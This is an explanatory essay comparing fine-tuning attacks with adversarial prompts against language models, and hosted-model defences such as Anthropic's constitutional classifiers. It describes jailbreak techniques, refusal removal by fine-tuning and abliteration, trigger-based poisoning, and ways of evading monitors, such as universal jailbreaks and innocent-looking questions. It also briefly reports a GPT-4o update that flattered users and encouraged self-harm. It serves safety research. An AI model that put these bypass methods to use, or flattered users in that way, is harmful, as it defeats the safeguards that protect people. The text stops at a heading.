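# Fine-tuning attacks and adversarial prompts: why modifiable models are harder to defend than hosted ones

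## Prompts, weights and the four levels of access

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. Companies that offer these models to the public train them to decline some requests, such as requests for help making a biological weapon, and add filters and account rules. People can try to get around these safeguards in two ways. They can word a request so that the model answers it anyway, using what researchers call an adversarial prompt, or jailbreak. They can also alter the model, most often by fine-tuning it, which means training a finished model further on a smaller dataset.

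The attacks an outsider can try depend on how the developer released the model. A hosted model runs on its provider's computers, and users reach it only through an app or an API (an interface through which other programs send it requests). Anyone can download, run and change an open-weight model.

### How a chat model comes to refuse

Developers build a chat model in two stages. In the first, pretraining, they train a neural network to predict each next word, or piece of a word, in an enormous body of text. After each batch of predictions, the training program adjusts the network's weights, which are billions of numbers, to improve its guesses. The weights come to reflect what the text contained about chemistry, contract law or cooking. A model at this stage continues the text it is given, so it may well follow a question with another question.

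In the later stage, the developer trains the model on examples of good replies and on ratings of its own replies, until it answers questions in a helpful tone. This stage includes refusal training, in which the developer pairs harmful requests with polite refusals and the model learns to refuse similar requests. Both stages change the same weights, with no separate place for refusals. The dangerous knowledge from pretraining mostly remains, which is part of why a little further training can make it accessible again.

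A model can be written as a function f(x; w). The input x is all the text the model receives, including any standing instructions, the conversation so far, attached documents and the latest question. The weights are w. The function gives a probability for each possible next piece of text, and the program then draws one at random, so the same x can produce different replies. A prompt attack searches for an x that makes f(x; w) harmful while w stays fixed. A fine-tuning attack replaces w with some w′ so that f(x; w′) answers a harmful request even when it is worded plainly. A prompt attack must therefore be included in every request, whereas someone who has changed the weights can ask directly.

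In their survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction. They count an attack as a fine-tuning attack only if it changes the model's behaviour by changing its parameters (another word for weights), and they exclude attacks that work only through prompts, examples or retrieved documents.

### Four levels of access

With chat access, a person types messages into an app. The provider writes the system prompt (standing instructions the model receives before the conversation) and chooses the sampling settings, which control how random each reply is. The user controls little beyond the wording of their messages.

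API access gives the customer control over more of x. The customer writes the system prompt, may be able to adjust the sampling, and can use a script to send the same request thousands of times. Repetition alone can produce harmful replies. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) put 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B, a small and by now old open-weight model, 100 times each, with no disguise and at an ordinary sampling setting. For half of the requests, a second model acting as judge rated at least one reply harmful. The same undisguised requests had scored zero in the team's main comparison. The team ran the model themselves, but the experiment did not require access to its weights, so an API customer could do the same to a hosted model whose provider did not watch for it.

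A fine-tuning API is a service that trains the provider's model on a customer's data and serves the result without handing over the weights, w. According to *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), the customer decides what goes into the dataset, while the provider can filter or modify it, chooses the training algorithm and its settings, and runs the finished model on its own servers. The customer can therefore change w only through a training process that the provider controls.

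The provider can also withdraw fine-tuning access. In May 2026 OpenAI told developers that it was changing the availability of its self-serve fine-tuning platform. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page adds that models that customers have already fine-tuned will run until the company retires their base models. Existing active customers can start new training jobs only until 6 January 2027, according to a customer who quoted the company's email on its forum, in *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*.

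*Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that Anthropic screens queries to its hosted models for signs of hacking or biological weapons work and can close accounts, while a downloaded model has no such filters and nobody can revoke access to it.

| Access | What an attacker can do | What the defender can see | What the defender can block | What the defender can patch | What the defender can withdraw |
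|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Choose the words of the conversation | Messages and replies, usually tied to an account | Messages, replies, accounts | Model, filters and system prompt, for all users at once | The account or the product |
| API | Also write the system prompt, adjust sampling, automate requests | The same, plus settings and request volume | The same, plus particular settings and request rates | Model and filters, though not the customer's own system prompt | The customer's access, a feature or the model |
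| Fine-tuning API | Also supply training data that changes the weights | The same, plus the dataset and the training run | Datasets, training jobs, replies from the fine-tuned model | Training method, filters, base model for later jobs | The fine-tuned model or the whole service |
| Downloaded weights | Change any weight, edit the model while it runs, leave out any filter | Nothing on the attacker's machine | Nothing after the download | Later releases only; old copies keep working | Nothing already downloaded |

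Access is cumulative down the table, so a person with the weights can do everything that people in the rows above can do. The rows classify the attacker's access rather than the model, because many people use open-weight models through a company that hosts them. That company can filter content and ban users like any other provider, but an attacker can avoid these controls by downloading the same model and running it elsewhere.

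### Measuring whether an attack worked

Most papers report an attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model answers under attack. With n requests and up to K replies allowed for each, the usual formula is

ASR = (number of requests with at least one harmful reply among K) / n

The size of K and the choice of judge who decides what "harmful" means can each change the result greatly. Suppose that each attempt at some request has an independent 1% chance of succeeding. The chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − 0.01)^K, which is about 60% for 90 attempts, as Nguyen and colleagues calculate. The chance rises only because the attacker tries more times, since the attack itself is no better.

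The choice of judge matters at least as much. The same team ran eight attacks against three small open-weight models and scored the replies in several ways. The crudest judge searches a reply for stock phrases of refusal and counts the attack as a success if it finds none. By that measure, translating the requests into languages with little training data, such as Scots Gaelic and Zulu, worked in 144 of 150 cases, or 96.0%. When a language model graded the replies on how specific and convincing they were, the figure fell to 4 in 150, or 2.7%, and the attack dropped from first place among the eight to last. The team read the final replies from one of the models and found that 31 of 50 merely translated the request back into English. The samples are small, and the team does not claim statistical significance or treat the stricter judge as infallible, but a gap of 93 points is hard to attribute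 to chance.

The stricter criteria come from Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*. They had tried to reproduce a published claim that translation into Scots Gaelic beat GPT-4 43% of the time, and got mostly vacuous or incoherent text. Their remedy, the StrongREJECT score, runs from 0 to 1, and higher is worse:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

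Here "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. A grading model rates the reply's specificity and convincingness from 1 to 5, and the formula uses those ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A reply with 4 for specificity and 3 for convincingness therefore gets (0.75 + 0.5) / 2, or 0.625. Refusals and gibberish both get 0. To check the measure, Souly and colleagues had five people label 1,361 replies. Phrase-matching overstated the harm by 0.484 on average, on a scale that goes up to 1, while the StrongREJECT rubric was off by 0.012.

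Scoring replies by how convincing they are is flawed, because fluent but wrong instructions can be very convincing. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of models whose developers filtered dangerous material out of the pretraining data, used a modified rubric that scores how correct the reply is. This is a better measure, but it requires a grader who knows the answer.

Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, found a way around the grader. They trained or instructed models to refuse harmless questions with known answers, mathematics problems for instance, then broke the refusals and checked the sums. What they call the jailbreak tax is the share of the original accuracy that goes missing:

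tax = (accuracy before − accuracy under jailbreak) / accuracy before

The accuracy figure includes only the questions that the jailbroken model answered, so refusals do not affect it. On mathematics, the worst attacks reduced accuracy by up to 92%, even though they got past the model's refusals nearly every time.

A broken model that answers everything badly does not count as a successful attack, because it can't give the attacker the help they wanted. The problem is at least as serious for changes to the weights, because clumsy training can wreck a model. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tried many training settings for each attack on each of 21 open-weight models. It kept the most harmful result among those that lost no more than a tenth of the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Without that limit, maximising the StrongREJECT harmfulness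 score alone produced a version of Qwen3-8B that looked very dangerous but whose MMLU-Pro score had fallen from 59% to 18%.

Defenders should not count on the tax, because it shrinks as models improve. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured an average loss of 33.1% for Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5 but only 7.7% for the much stronger Opus 4.6 at its highest thinking effort. The tax also matters only to attackers who want competent help. Huang and colleagues describe a customer who spoils a fine-tuned model on purpose so that its provider takes the blame for what it says, and bad answers may suit that customer perfectly well.

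### Cases near the line

The distinction between x and w looks clean on paper, and a few cases test it.

Many-shot jailbreaking uses a long prompt packed with examples of an assistant answering harmful questions. Nikolić and colleagues used 50, 100 or 200 examples at a time, and the attack carried little jailbreak tax in their tests. It closely resembles fine-tuning, since the attacker supplies demonstrations and the model's behaviour shifts to match them. But the weights w don't change, and the old behaviour returns when the examples are removed. A provider can also see every example in the request. Nikolić and colleagues therefore classify it as a prompt attack and list fine-tuning separately.

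Another trick is to write the start of the model's reply for it, so that the model continues from an opening that already agrees to help. A language model produces each word from all the text before it, including its own reply, so a forged opening is part of x and this is also a prompt attack. Chat apps normally don't let users write the model's side of the conversation, and APIs may or may not, but anyone running downloaded weights always can.

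Edits to activations are harder to place. Activations are the intermediate numbers that a network computes on its way from input to output, and a person running the model can alter them as it works. The text of x is unchanged, and so is the file of weights. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) groups such edits with changes to the weights, under the name of tampering, and sets both against attacks on the input. Hossain and colleagues adopt the same definition. It is the right grouping, for a practical reason and a mathematical one. An outsider needs to run the model to reach its activations, which in practice means having the weights. And some activation edits are weight edits in disguise: adding a fixed vector to a layer's output on every run gives exactly the same result as adding that vector to the layer's bias, which is one of its weights.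 (Abliteration, an edit that suppresses a model's tendency to refuse, makes a change of this general sort permanent.)

An attacker who poisons training data may never touch the model. They plant harmful examples in a dataset, and somebody else trains on it. This counts as a weight attack because training on those examples changes w. In the survey by Li and colleagues, tampering with fine-tuning data is the most common assumption about what an attacker can do. The survey also covers attackers who publish a malicious adapter, a small add-on set of weights that other people download and merge into their own models. Neither attacker needs any of the four levels of access to the victim's model, because the victim does the training or merging. Some poisoning attacks involve both weights and prompts. The planted behaviour appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, so the attack needs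 a changed w to create the behaviour and a chosen x to set it off.

Stealing a model's weights moves the thief from the top row of the table to the bottom. The theft is neither kind of attack itself, but it can lead to either. The thief can fine-tune the copy, and can also use it to search for adversarial prompts to try on the hosted original. Some search methods need the weights because they follow gradients, which are calculations of how a small change in the input would shift the output. The provider can still patch the original against prompts found this way, but has no more control over the stolen copy than over a model it had published.

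### Damage without an attacker

Fine-tuning can weaken safeguards when nobody means it to. A company trains a model on its customer-service logs, say, and the new version refuses less than the old one. On the usage here this is tampering, a word for the effect on the safeguards, but not a fine-tuning attack, which takes intent. (Usage varies. Huang and colleagues speak of "unintentional attackers", customers whose data contains harmful examples that they failed to notice.)

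The size of the accidental effect depends on the data and the training. When Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a version of Llama 2 only on a standard dataset of short texts labelled by sentiment, its harmfulness hardly changed, though they cite several other studies in which harmless data did damage. Li and colleagues also found, in their own experiments, that purely harmless samples could compromise the safeguards of chat-trained models. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Hossain and colleagues report an average StrongREJECT score of 0.35 after harmless fine-tuning and 0.85 after malicious attacks. The 0.35 score probably overstates the harm from ordinary accidents, because they searched for the training settings that did the most harm while keeping the model's loss of ability within a limit, and a company tuning a customer-service bot would have no reason to do that.

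Accidents in fine-tuning are easy to miss. As Huang and colleagues raised the share of harmful examples in the training data, the model grew more harmful but its accuracy on the customer's own task barely changed, so a customer who tested only that task would not notice the problem. Accidents are easier to repair than attacks, though, because a customer who learns of the problem has good reason to accept a fix, such as another round of refusal training, while an attacker with the weights on their own machine will skip it.

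## The argument that training access is harder to defend

The general claim behind the table of access levels is that a model's safeguards are harder to defend when an attacker can reach more of the model. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) make this claim about published weights in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. They write that, compared with closed models, "the attack surface for open-weight models is larger" and researchers have studied the defences less. The paper's 22 authors include staff of the UK AI Security Institute and of Hugging Face, a company that distributes open models. The general claim rests on five premises that need different kinds of support.

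1. Each level of access includes the attacks available at the level below.
2. The defender's options shrink as access grows.
3. Once the weights are public, the defender has made their only move, and the attacker can keep moving.
4. A successful attack on published weights lasts, and other people can copy the result.
5. Removing a model's refusals costs much less than instilling them.

### More attacks and fewer defences

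Call the first premise the inclusion argument. Write A for the set of attacks open to somebody, and H(a, d) for the harm that attack a achieves against defences d on a given model. The worst case is the largest value of H over the whole set. Adding members to a set can't lower its maximum, so if a larger set A′ contains A, then

max over a in A′ of H(a, d) ≥ max over a in A of H(a, d)

This is a fact about sets and would hold for any software. It applies here because the levels of access are cumulative. The inequality requires that the model and defences be the same on both sides and that H refer to the best possible attack, which may be better than any attack anyone has tried.

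Carlini, Athalye and colleagues made a version of this argument in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), before chatbots were common. They point out that a defence that withstands an attacker with complete knowledge of a model will also withstand an attacker with none, but that the reverse doesn't follow. Their attackers could read the weights but not change them, because they excluded powers that would let an attacker trivially bypass the defences they had in mind. Attackers can change the weights of published language models, and by the same logic, a defence that withstands attackers who can only read the weights won't necessarily withstand those who can also change them.

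*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* tests this with real attacks on 65 versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that had been trained to forget hazardous biology. The attacks tried to bring the knowledge back. The better of two fine-tuning attacks matched or beat the best of five prompt attacks on 64 of the 65 models. Against a prompt attack that the UK AI Security Institute had kept private, fine-tuning did at least as well on 60. On the original model, before any forgetting, the best prompt attack raised the score on a test of hazardous biology from 0.70 to 0.75, while the best tampering attack reached only 0.71. These exceptions don't contradict the inclusion argument, because somebody with the weights could have used the winning prompt too, but they show that the result of one fine-tuning attack isn't a guaranteed upper bound on what prompts can achieve.

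So far the defences have stayed fixed, and in practice they don't. Let D be the set of defences available, and suppose the defender picks the one that makes the worst case as mild as possible:

V(A, D) = min over d in D of max over a in A of H(a, d)

V either rises or stays the same when A grows or D shrinks. Publishing the weights makes A larger and D smaller. As Casper and colleagues stress, D loses the host's filters, monitoring and power to withdraw the model. Hossain and colleagues sort defences against tampering into those that strengthen the model before release, those that alter the customer's fine-tuning as it runs, and those that repair the model afterwards. A company that runs a fine-tuning service can use all three kinds, whereas a developer that publishes its weights can use only the first, so publication adds no defence that the host lacked.

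Publishing a model's weights gives the developer no new way to defend that model. It does let outsiders study the model, and Casper and colleagues count the extra research and testing as a real benefit. That work may well lead to better defences, but only for later models.

### Who moves last

The formula for V assumes that the defender chooses first and the attacker responds. This is what happens with published weights. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, describe a defender who acts once, before release, and an attacker who then controls every later change to the model. They argue that training for longer does not solve the defender's problem, because the defender must commit to some fixed amount of training, and the attacker can look at the result and decide to exceed that amount.

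They tested this in 72 runs, applying six published defences to four open-weight models and fine-tuning each defended model on harmful examples at three different learning rates. The attack was ordinary, but they kept it going for three passes through 9,000 examples. In all 72 runs the model ended up more harmful than at release, with an average rise of 0.372 in StrongREJECT score. However, one defence kept harmfulness low throughout on one of the four models.

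A host can change its defense after seeing an attack. If it could always respond last, the relevant quantity would be max over a of min over d of H(a, d), which is never larger than V, by a standard result in game theory. Real hosts fall somewhere between these two cases, because they patch a weakness after somebody has exploited it, and attackers then try to defeat the patch.

There is a limit to how long an attacker has reason to keep going, though the defender doesn't set it. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) excludes attackers who would spend a significant fraction of the compute used for pretraining, because they could train their own model without safeguards for a similar amount of money. A defence that raised the cost of tampering to that level would do about as much as anyone could ask.

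Casper and colleagues describe two cases that illustrate the permanence of an open-weight release. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, so OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not have done the same with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. A developer can publish a corrected version of an open model, but the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that the correction helps only where downstream developers adopt it.

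An attacker's work spreads in the same way. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. One skilled person can do the job and everybody else can download the outcome. (A jailbreak prompt is even easier to copy, being only text. What it lacks is the permanence, since a host can close the gap for all its users at once.)

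The last premise, that refusals are cheap to remove, holds for current training methods, but better methods could make it false. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can reverse open models' safeguards. In practice, the argument depends mostly on this premise, because if reversing the safeguards cost as much as training a model from scratch, publishing the weights would give an attacker very little, even if the other four premises were true. Casper and colleagues think enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, so a defence can at best make the process burdensome. They add that even when safeguards last through thousands of training steps, removing them may take an attacker only minutes and tens of dollars.

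### A project that needs fifty answers

An example with invented numbers shows how much the host's position can be worth. Suppose that a harmful project needs 50 answers from a hosted model, that each answer takes one attempt, and that each attempt has a 0.9 probability of escaping the provider's notice. If the attempts are independent, the probability of finishing the project unnoticed is

0.9^50 ≈ 0.005, or about 0.5%

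A monitor that misses nine out of ten harmful requests still catches almost every project that requires fifty of them. If each answer took three attempts instead of one, the chance of finishing unnoticed would fall to about one in seven million. This calculation doesn't apply to downloaded weights, because no one is there to notice any of the attempts.

The figure depends heavily on its assumptions. If the chance of escaping notice rises from 0.9 to 0.99, the attacker finishes unnoticed about 60% of the time. The protection comes from the length of the project, so the original monitor stops only one attacker in ten when the project needs a single answer.

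It also matters what happens after the provider notices. An attacker who loses an account may open another and carry on, in which case 50 attempts bring about five bans on average and the project becomes slower without becoming impossible. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, model safeguards in this way, as a cost in time. Without safeguards, a person who makes Q harmful requests a day needs r/Q days for r requests. With safeguards they need

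r/Q + E(r)

where E(r) is the total time they spend getting round the safeguards. To put more invented numbers in: at ten answers a day, 50 answers take 5 days. If each of the five bans costs the attacker four days, because the provider checks identities and a new account is hard to get, the total becomes 25 days. Somebody using downloaded weights might spend two days at the start on finding or making a version without refusals, and would finish in 7. The gap widens for longer projects. At 500 answers the host's customer needs 250 days and the downloader 52, because E(r) grows with every request to a hosted model and stays flat for a downloaded one.

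All of this assumes that the 50 attempts are independent, which they aren't if the attacker uses a universal jailbreak. Clymer and colleagues define this as a mechanical way of rewriting any question so that the guarded model answers as fully as an unguarded one would. Suppose the attacker uses one such template for every request, and there is a 90% chance that the provider's monitor can't detect it. Each request still has a 90% chance of escaping notice, but the requests now succeed or fail together. Either the monitor misses all 50 or it catches the first, so the attacker finishes unnoticed 90% of the time, compared with 0.5% if the attempts were independent. The monitor's record on individual requests is the same in both cases, so a provider can't infer from that record alone how well it is protected against long projects.

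When a universal jailbreak is circulating, a host is temporarily in nearly the same position as a developer that has published its weights, except that the host can still discover the jailbreak and patch it. Clymer and colleagues describe a hypothetical developer that updates its models daily with newly discovered jailbreaks and has a month to correct a dangerous deployment. In their simulation, which uses illustrative settings, risk takes three months to cross the danger threshold after a universal jailbreak appears, because the attackers' projects are slow. They acknowledge that this argument is hard to make for harms that require only a few requests or a few days.

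### Objections and replies

Fine-tuning a model takes skill and hardware that typing a prompt does not, but people who download the fine-tuned model don't need that skill. In the experiments on 65 models described above, the tampering attacks needed less computation than the leading automated searches for adversarial prompts. Somebody still has to run the model, though, and the largest models need expensive or rented machines. An attacker who wants to add a capability also has to find data to teach it, and Casper and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how much this limits attackers.

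Tampering that removes a model's safeguards can also damage its general ability. Some defences aim for this outcome, and in several of the runs by Zloczower and colleagues harmfulness rose only as general ability fell. This is a weak reply to the argument in general, because attackers can try many settings and keep the best version. Hossain and colleagues limited how much ability a model could lose, and at least one attack on each of their 21 models still produced a StrongREJECT score above 0.74. They measured ability on only 560 questions, so they could have missed a loss in some narrow skill.

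A stronger objection is that the most capable models are hosted. For a hard enough task, a weak model is useless even if it never refuses, so the attacker must use a hosted model and risk being detected. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) measures the harm from a strong, guarded model by how much it adds to what the attacker could already do with a weak, unguarded one.

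The paper also describes how an attacker can combine the two by asking the strong model only innocent-looking questions. In the fifty-answer example, that would raise the chance of each attempt going unnoticed to well above 0.9.

Hosted models' lead over open ones is also short. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts it at less than a year on prominent benchmarks, and *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that gpt-oss-120b came within 1.2 percentage points of OpenAI's leading closed model on a test of practical biological knowledge. Once an open model is good enough for a task, a better hosted model makes little difference to someone who wants to do it. In any case, the objection compares two different models, so it does not affect the inclusion argument, which concerns a single model.

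Prompt defences also fail when attackers adapt to them. Carlini and colleagues observed in 2019 that other researchers quickly broke most published defences against adversarial inputs, and hosted chat models have had the same problem. In July 2026, Timm, Struppek and colleagues ran 1,000 randomly assembled jailbreaks and 500 expert-guided ones against four leading hosted models (*AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). They called a jailbreak universal if it worked on more than 75% of harmful requests in at least one field, such as chemical weapons or hacking. With random search, finding one cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. They found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

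The $58 is in the same range as the tens of dollars that Casper and colleagues give for fine-tuning. Both figures are rough and they measure different things, but they make it hard to argue that a hosted model is always much more expensive to break. The inclusion argument doesn't imply that it is, since its inequality allows equality. Where prompts already extract everything a model knows, access to the weights can't extract more. The host's only advantage is then that it can repair the weakness, which helps only if it does so.

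Fine-tuning APIs don't fit a simple division into open and closed. The customer can change the weights, and refusals are as easy to remove there as anywhere. Casper and colleagues note that several of the studies showing that safeguards are fragile used such services to tamper with models. But the provider keeps control of the training and the resulting model, and the customer has no file to pass on. So the first and last premises apply in full, the premise that the defender has fewer options applies in part, and the two about irreversibility don't apply at all. These differences are a good reason to speak of degrees of access, but defence still gets harder as access grows.

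### What "harder" means when the models differ

The argument supports the claim that giving people more access to a given model won't reduce the worst harm they can do with it and will probably increase it. It can't be used to rank different models. A published model whose developer kept dangerous biology out of the pretraining data may be less useful to an attacker than a hosted model that learned the material and is poorly safeguarded. Hosted models also aren't equally hard to break; Timm and colleagues found that the cost of breaking leading models varied more than a hundredfold.

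"Harder to defend" also doesn't mean "more dangerous", and whether open-weight models are more dangerous is disputed. Casper and colleagues, who make the case about tampering at length, write that it is unclear how much counterfactual risk open-weight models will pose compared with closed ones, citing a 2024 paper by Kapoor and colleagues. Counterfactual risk is the harm that would not have happened without the release. If an attacker could get the same help from a search engine, a textbook or another model, one more model with removable safeguards adds little risk, however easy they are to remove. If this challenge is right, all five premises can be true without a large risk following from them.

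The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a similar test, which it calls marginal risk, and cautions that small increases in risk can add up to a substantial one over time. If each developer compares its release only with the models already out, every release can look harmless while the total risk keeps growing.

Access to one model can also help an attacker against another, an effect that comparing models one at a time misses. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) reports that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, both hosted models with private weights, used prompts that researchers had first developed on open models.

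## Defending a hosted model against adversarial prompts

The provider of a hosted model controls everything that happens between a customer's request and the reply. The customer chooses x but doesn't receive f(x; w) directly, only what the provider's safeguards let through. If F stands for those safeguards and a for the customer's account, the customer gets

reply = F(a, x, f(x; w))

An adversarial prompt has to get a harmful answer out of the model and past the provider's filters. The provider can change these filters at any time without retraining the model, and can apply different filters to different accounts.

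### The layers a request meets

Before a customer types anything, a provider can ask for a payment card or proof of identity, and can reserve a risky product for customers it has vetted. These checks need almost no computing, but they don't show what a customer will ask, and they turn away honest people who can't or won't identify themselves.

Each request then goes to an input filter, usually a classifier, which is a model that sorts text into categories such as harmful and harmless. The filter can stop a request before the main model processes it, but it has to classify the request without the main model's answer. Harmless questions that contain alarming words are hard to classify. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a shopkeeper who asks which shoplifting methods to look out for.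 A filter that relies on keywords can't distinguish this question from a thief's.

If the request gets through, the main model may still refuse it. Refusals require almost no extra computation, because the model has to process the request anyway, but models also refuse harmless questions that resemble harmful ones. Developers can make a model harder to fool by training it on examples of attacks. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) describe how Google DeepMind trained Gemini to resist instructions that a third party hides in, say, an email that the model will read for a user. The training did not noticeably worsen performance on other tasks. The researchers consider it useful but insufficient by itself, because nobody can list every possible attack in advance.

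An output filter checks the reply while the model is still writing it and can cut it off midway. The provider can't take back words that are already on the user's screen, so the filter has to judge incomplete text. Waiting for more evidence lets the user see more of a harmful reply, but stopping early cuts off more harmless ones. The filter also has to run throughout the reply, which takes a lot of compute unless it is much smaller than the main model.

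The provider can review its logs after the model has replied. A review can compare many conversations from one account, or similar requests from several, and uncover a harmful project whose individual requests all looked innocent. This doesn't delay replies, but it can't stop harmful ones from being sent. It requires human reviewers as well as computing, and a false alarm puts an innocent customer under investigation.

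When a review confirms misuse, the provider can ban the account. It can also patch the weakness by retraining a filter or the model on the attack. Patches can increase false alarms, so the provider has to test them on ordinary traffic. Most of these layers still work when a customer has fine-tuned the hosted model, but anyone running downloaded weights can leave them out.

### How Anthropic trains its filters

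*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes two filters that Anthropic built, one for requests and one for replies. The name refers to their "constitution", a plain-language list of what the filters should allow and block. The list for chemical weapons allows explanations of high-school chemistry and blocks help with acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals.

The team gave the list to a model without refusal training and had it write requests in every category, along with harmful and harmless replies. They multiplied these examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. They also had a model invent new attacks, and added a lot of harmless text so that the classifiers would learn not to flag it. Finally, they fine-tuned language models to tell harmful text from harmless text. To cover a new danger, the team can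 edit the list and generate new training data without waiting for real cases of misuse.

The output classifier has to judge a reply before it is complete. During training it makes a prediction after every token (a word or piece of a word), and training reduces this total penalty:

loss = λ × L_text + Σ BCE(y, p(t)), summed over every token t in the reply

Here y is 1 if the complete reply is harmful and 0 if it isn't, and p(t) is the predicted probability of harm after t tokens. BCE, or binary cross-entropy, is a penalty that grows as the prediction moves away from y. L_text is the usual penalty for predicting the next token badly, weighted by λ. The team included it to stabilise training.

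At the start of training, p(t) was the classifier's score at token t alone. The team gradually replaced it with the highest score up to that token. This matches how the filter works in use, where a single high score ends the reply.

### What the 2025 tests found

To test a prototype, Anthropic ran a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for finding flaws. It invited 405 people, of whom about 183 actively took part, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, which meant a single method that would get the model to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it was at least half as detailed as one from a version of the model without safeguards. Anthropic told participants how the system was built and let them resubmit after feedback.

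Sharma and colleagues estimate that the participants worked a total of about 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. None of the participants' 113 reports answered all ten questions. Under a stricter standard, which required about as much detail as the unguarded model gave, the most successful participant answered six questions across all their reports. One report had seemed to succeed completely because a programming error let up to 128 more tokens through after the output filter raised an alarm.

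The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which is far too much for a product. A filter that refuses this often will also stop many attacks, so the bounty result is weaker evidence than one might assume from the number of hours.

The team then built a more lenient version and tested it with an automated set of jailbreaks, some of them unlike anything in the training data. With refusal training alone, 86% of these attempts succeeded. Adding the classifiers cut that to below 5%. In a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, and the cost of running the model rose by 23.7%. This version covered only chemical weapons, but with the broader list from the bounty, the improved method wrongly refused about 1.74% of traffic.

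A separate comparison shows what each layer contributed. The team took a random tenth of the prompts from the bounty and ran them against the same model with different safeguards:

| Safeguards | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | about 16% |
| Refusal training | about 14% |
| Refusal training and input filter | 2% |
| Refusal training, input filter and output filter | 0.5% |

This sample probably understates the benefit of refusal training, which appears close to zero here. Participants wrote these prompts to get past a guarded model, so they had little reason to send anything it would refuse outright. Many made their questions sound harmless, which the team thinks is why even the unguarded model gave a harmful answer only 16% of the time.

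### A cheaper successor

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, began by looking for ways around the earlier system. Each of its classifiers read only the request or only the reply, so attackers could disguise either one to look harmless unless the two were read together. The disguises also made the model's answers worse. On GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, two such attacks cut the accuracy of Claude Opus 4 from 74.2% to 49% and 32.3%, a relative loss (or "jailbreak tax") of 34% and 56%. This did little to reassure the team, because the gap between the two results suggests that attackers could find a disguise that reduces accuracy less.

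The researchers' remedy was an exchange classifier, which reads the reply together with the request. It used 50% more compute than the earlier pair of classifiers, so they put a lighter check in front of it and sent on only the exchanges that looked suspicious. Many false alarms are acceptable in the first check because a flagged exchange gets a closer look instead of a refusal.

In the final version the cheap check is a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the main model's own activations and turns it into a probability:

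p = σ(W·ψ + b)

Here ψ is the activations at the current token, W and b are learned weights, and σ maps any number to one between 0 and 1. The probe adds almost no computation because the main model computes ψ anyway. For a typical model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier, and the system then combines the two scores with nearly equal weight. The combined score outperformed either score alone, apparently because the probe and the classifier make different mistakes.

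Anthropic tested four designs through bounties with eight target questions. In the table below, a serious flaw is an attack that got the model to answer more than five of the eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model.

| Design | Computing cost (earlier pair = 100) | Serious flaws found | Flaws per 1,000 attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier pair of classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.019 | 0.073% |
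| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage check | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Final version with probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

The large saving in computing is hard to dispute, but the gain in robustness is less certain because testers found so few serious flaws. If the final version had been no better than the earlier pair, testers would have expected to find about 3.7 serious flaws in 198,000 attempts, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The improvement in the refusal rate also depends on the baseline. Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% with the 0.38% that Anthropic reported in 2025, but their own rebuilt version of the earlier design had a refusal rate of only 0.073%.

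In about 1,736 hours of attacks on the final version, nobody found a way to make the model answer all eight questions in at least half the detail. Nobody managed this against the two-stage check during its bounty either, but a footnote in the paper says that experts working outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools.

### Attackers who adapt

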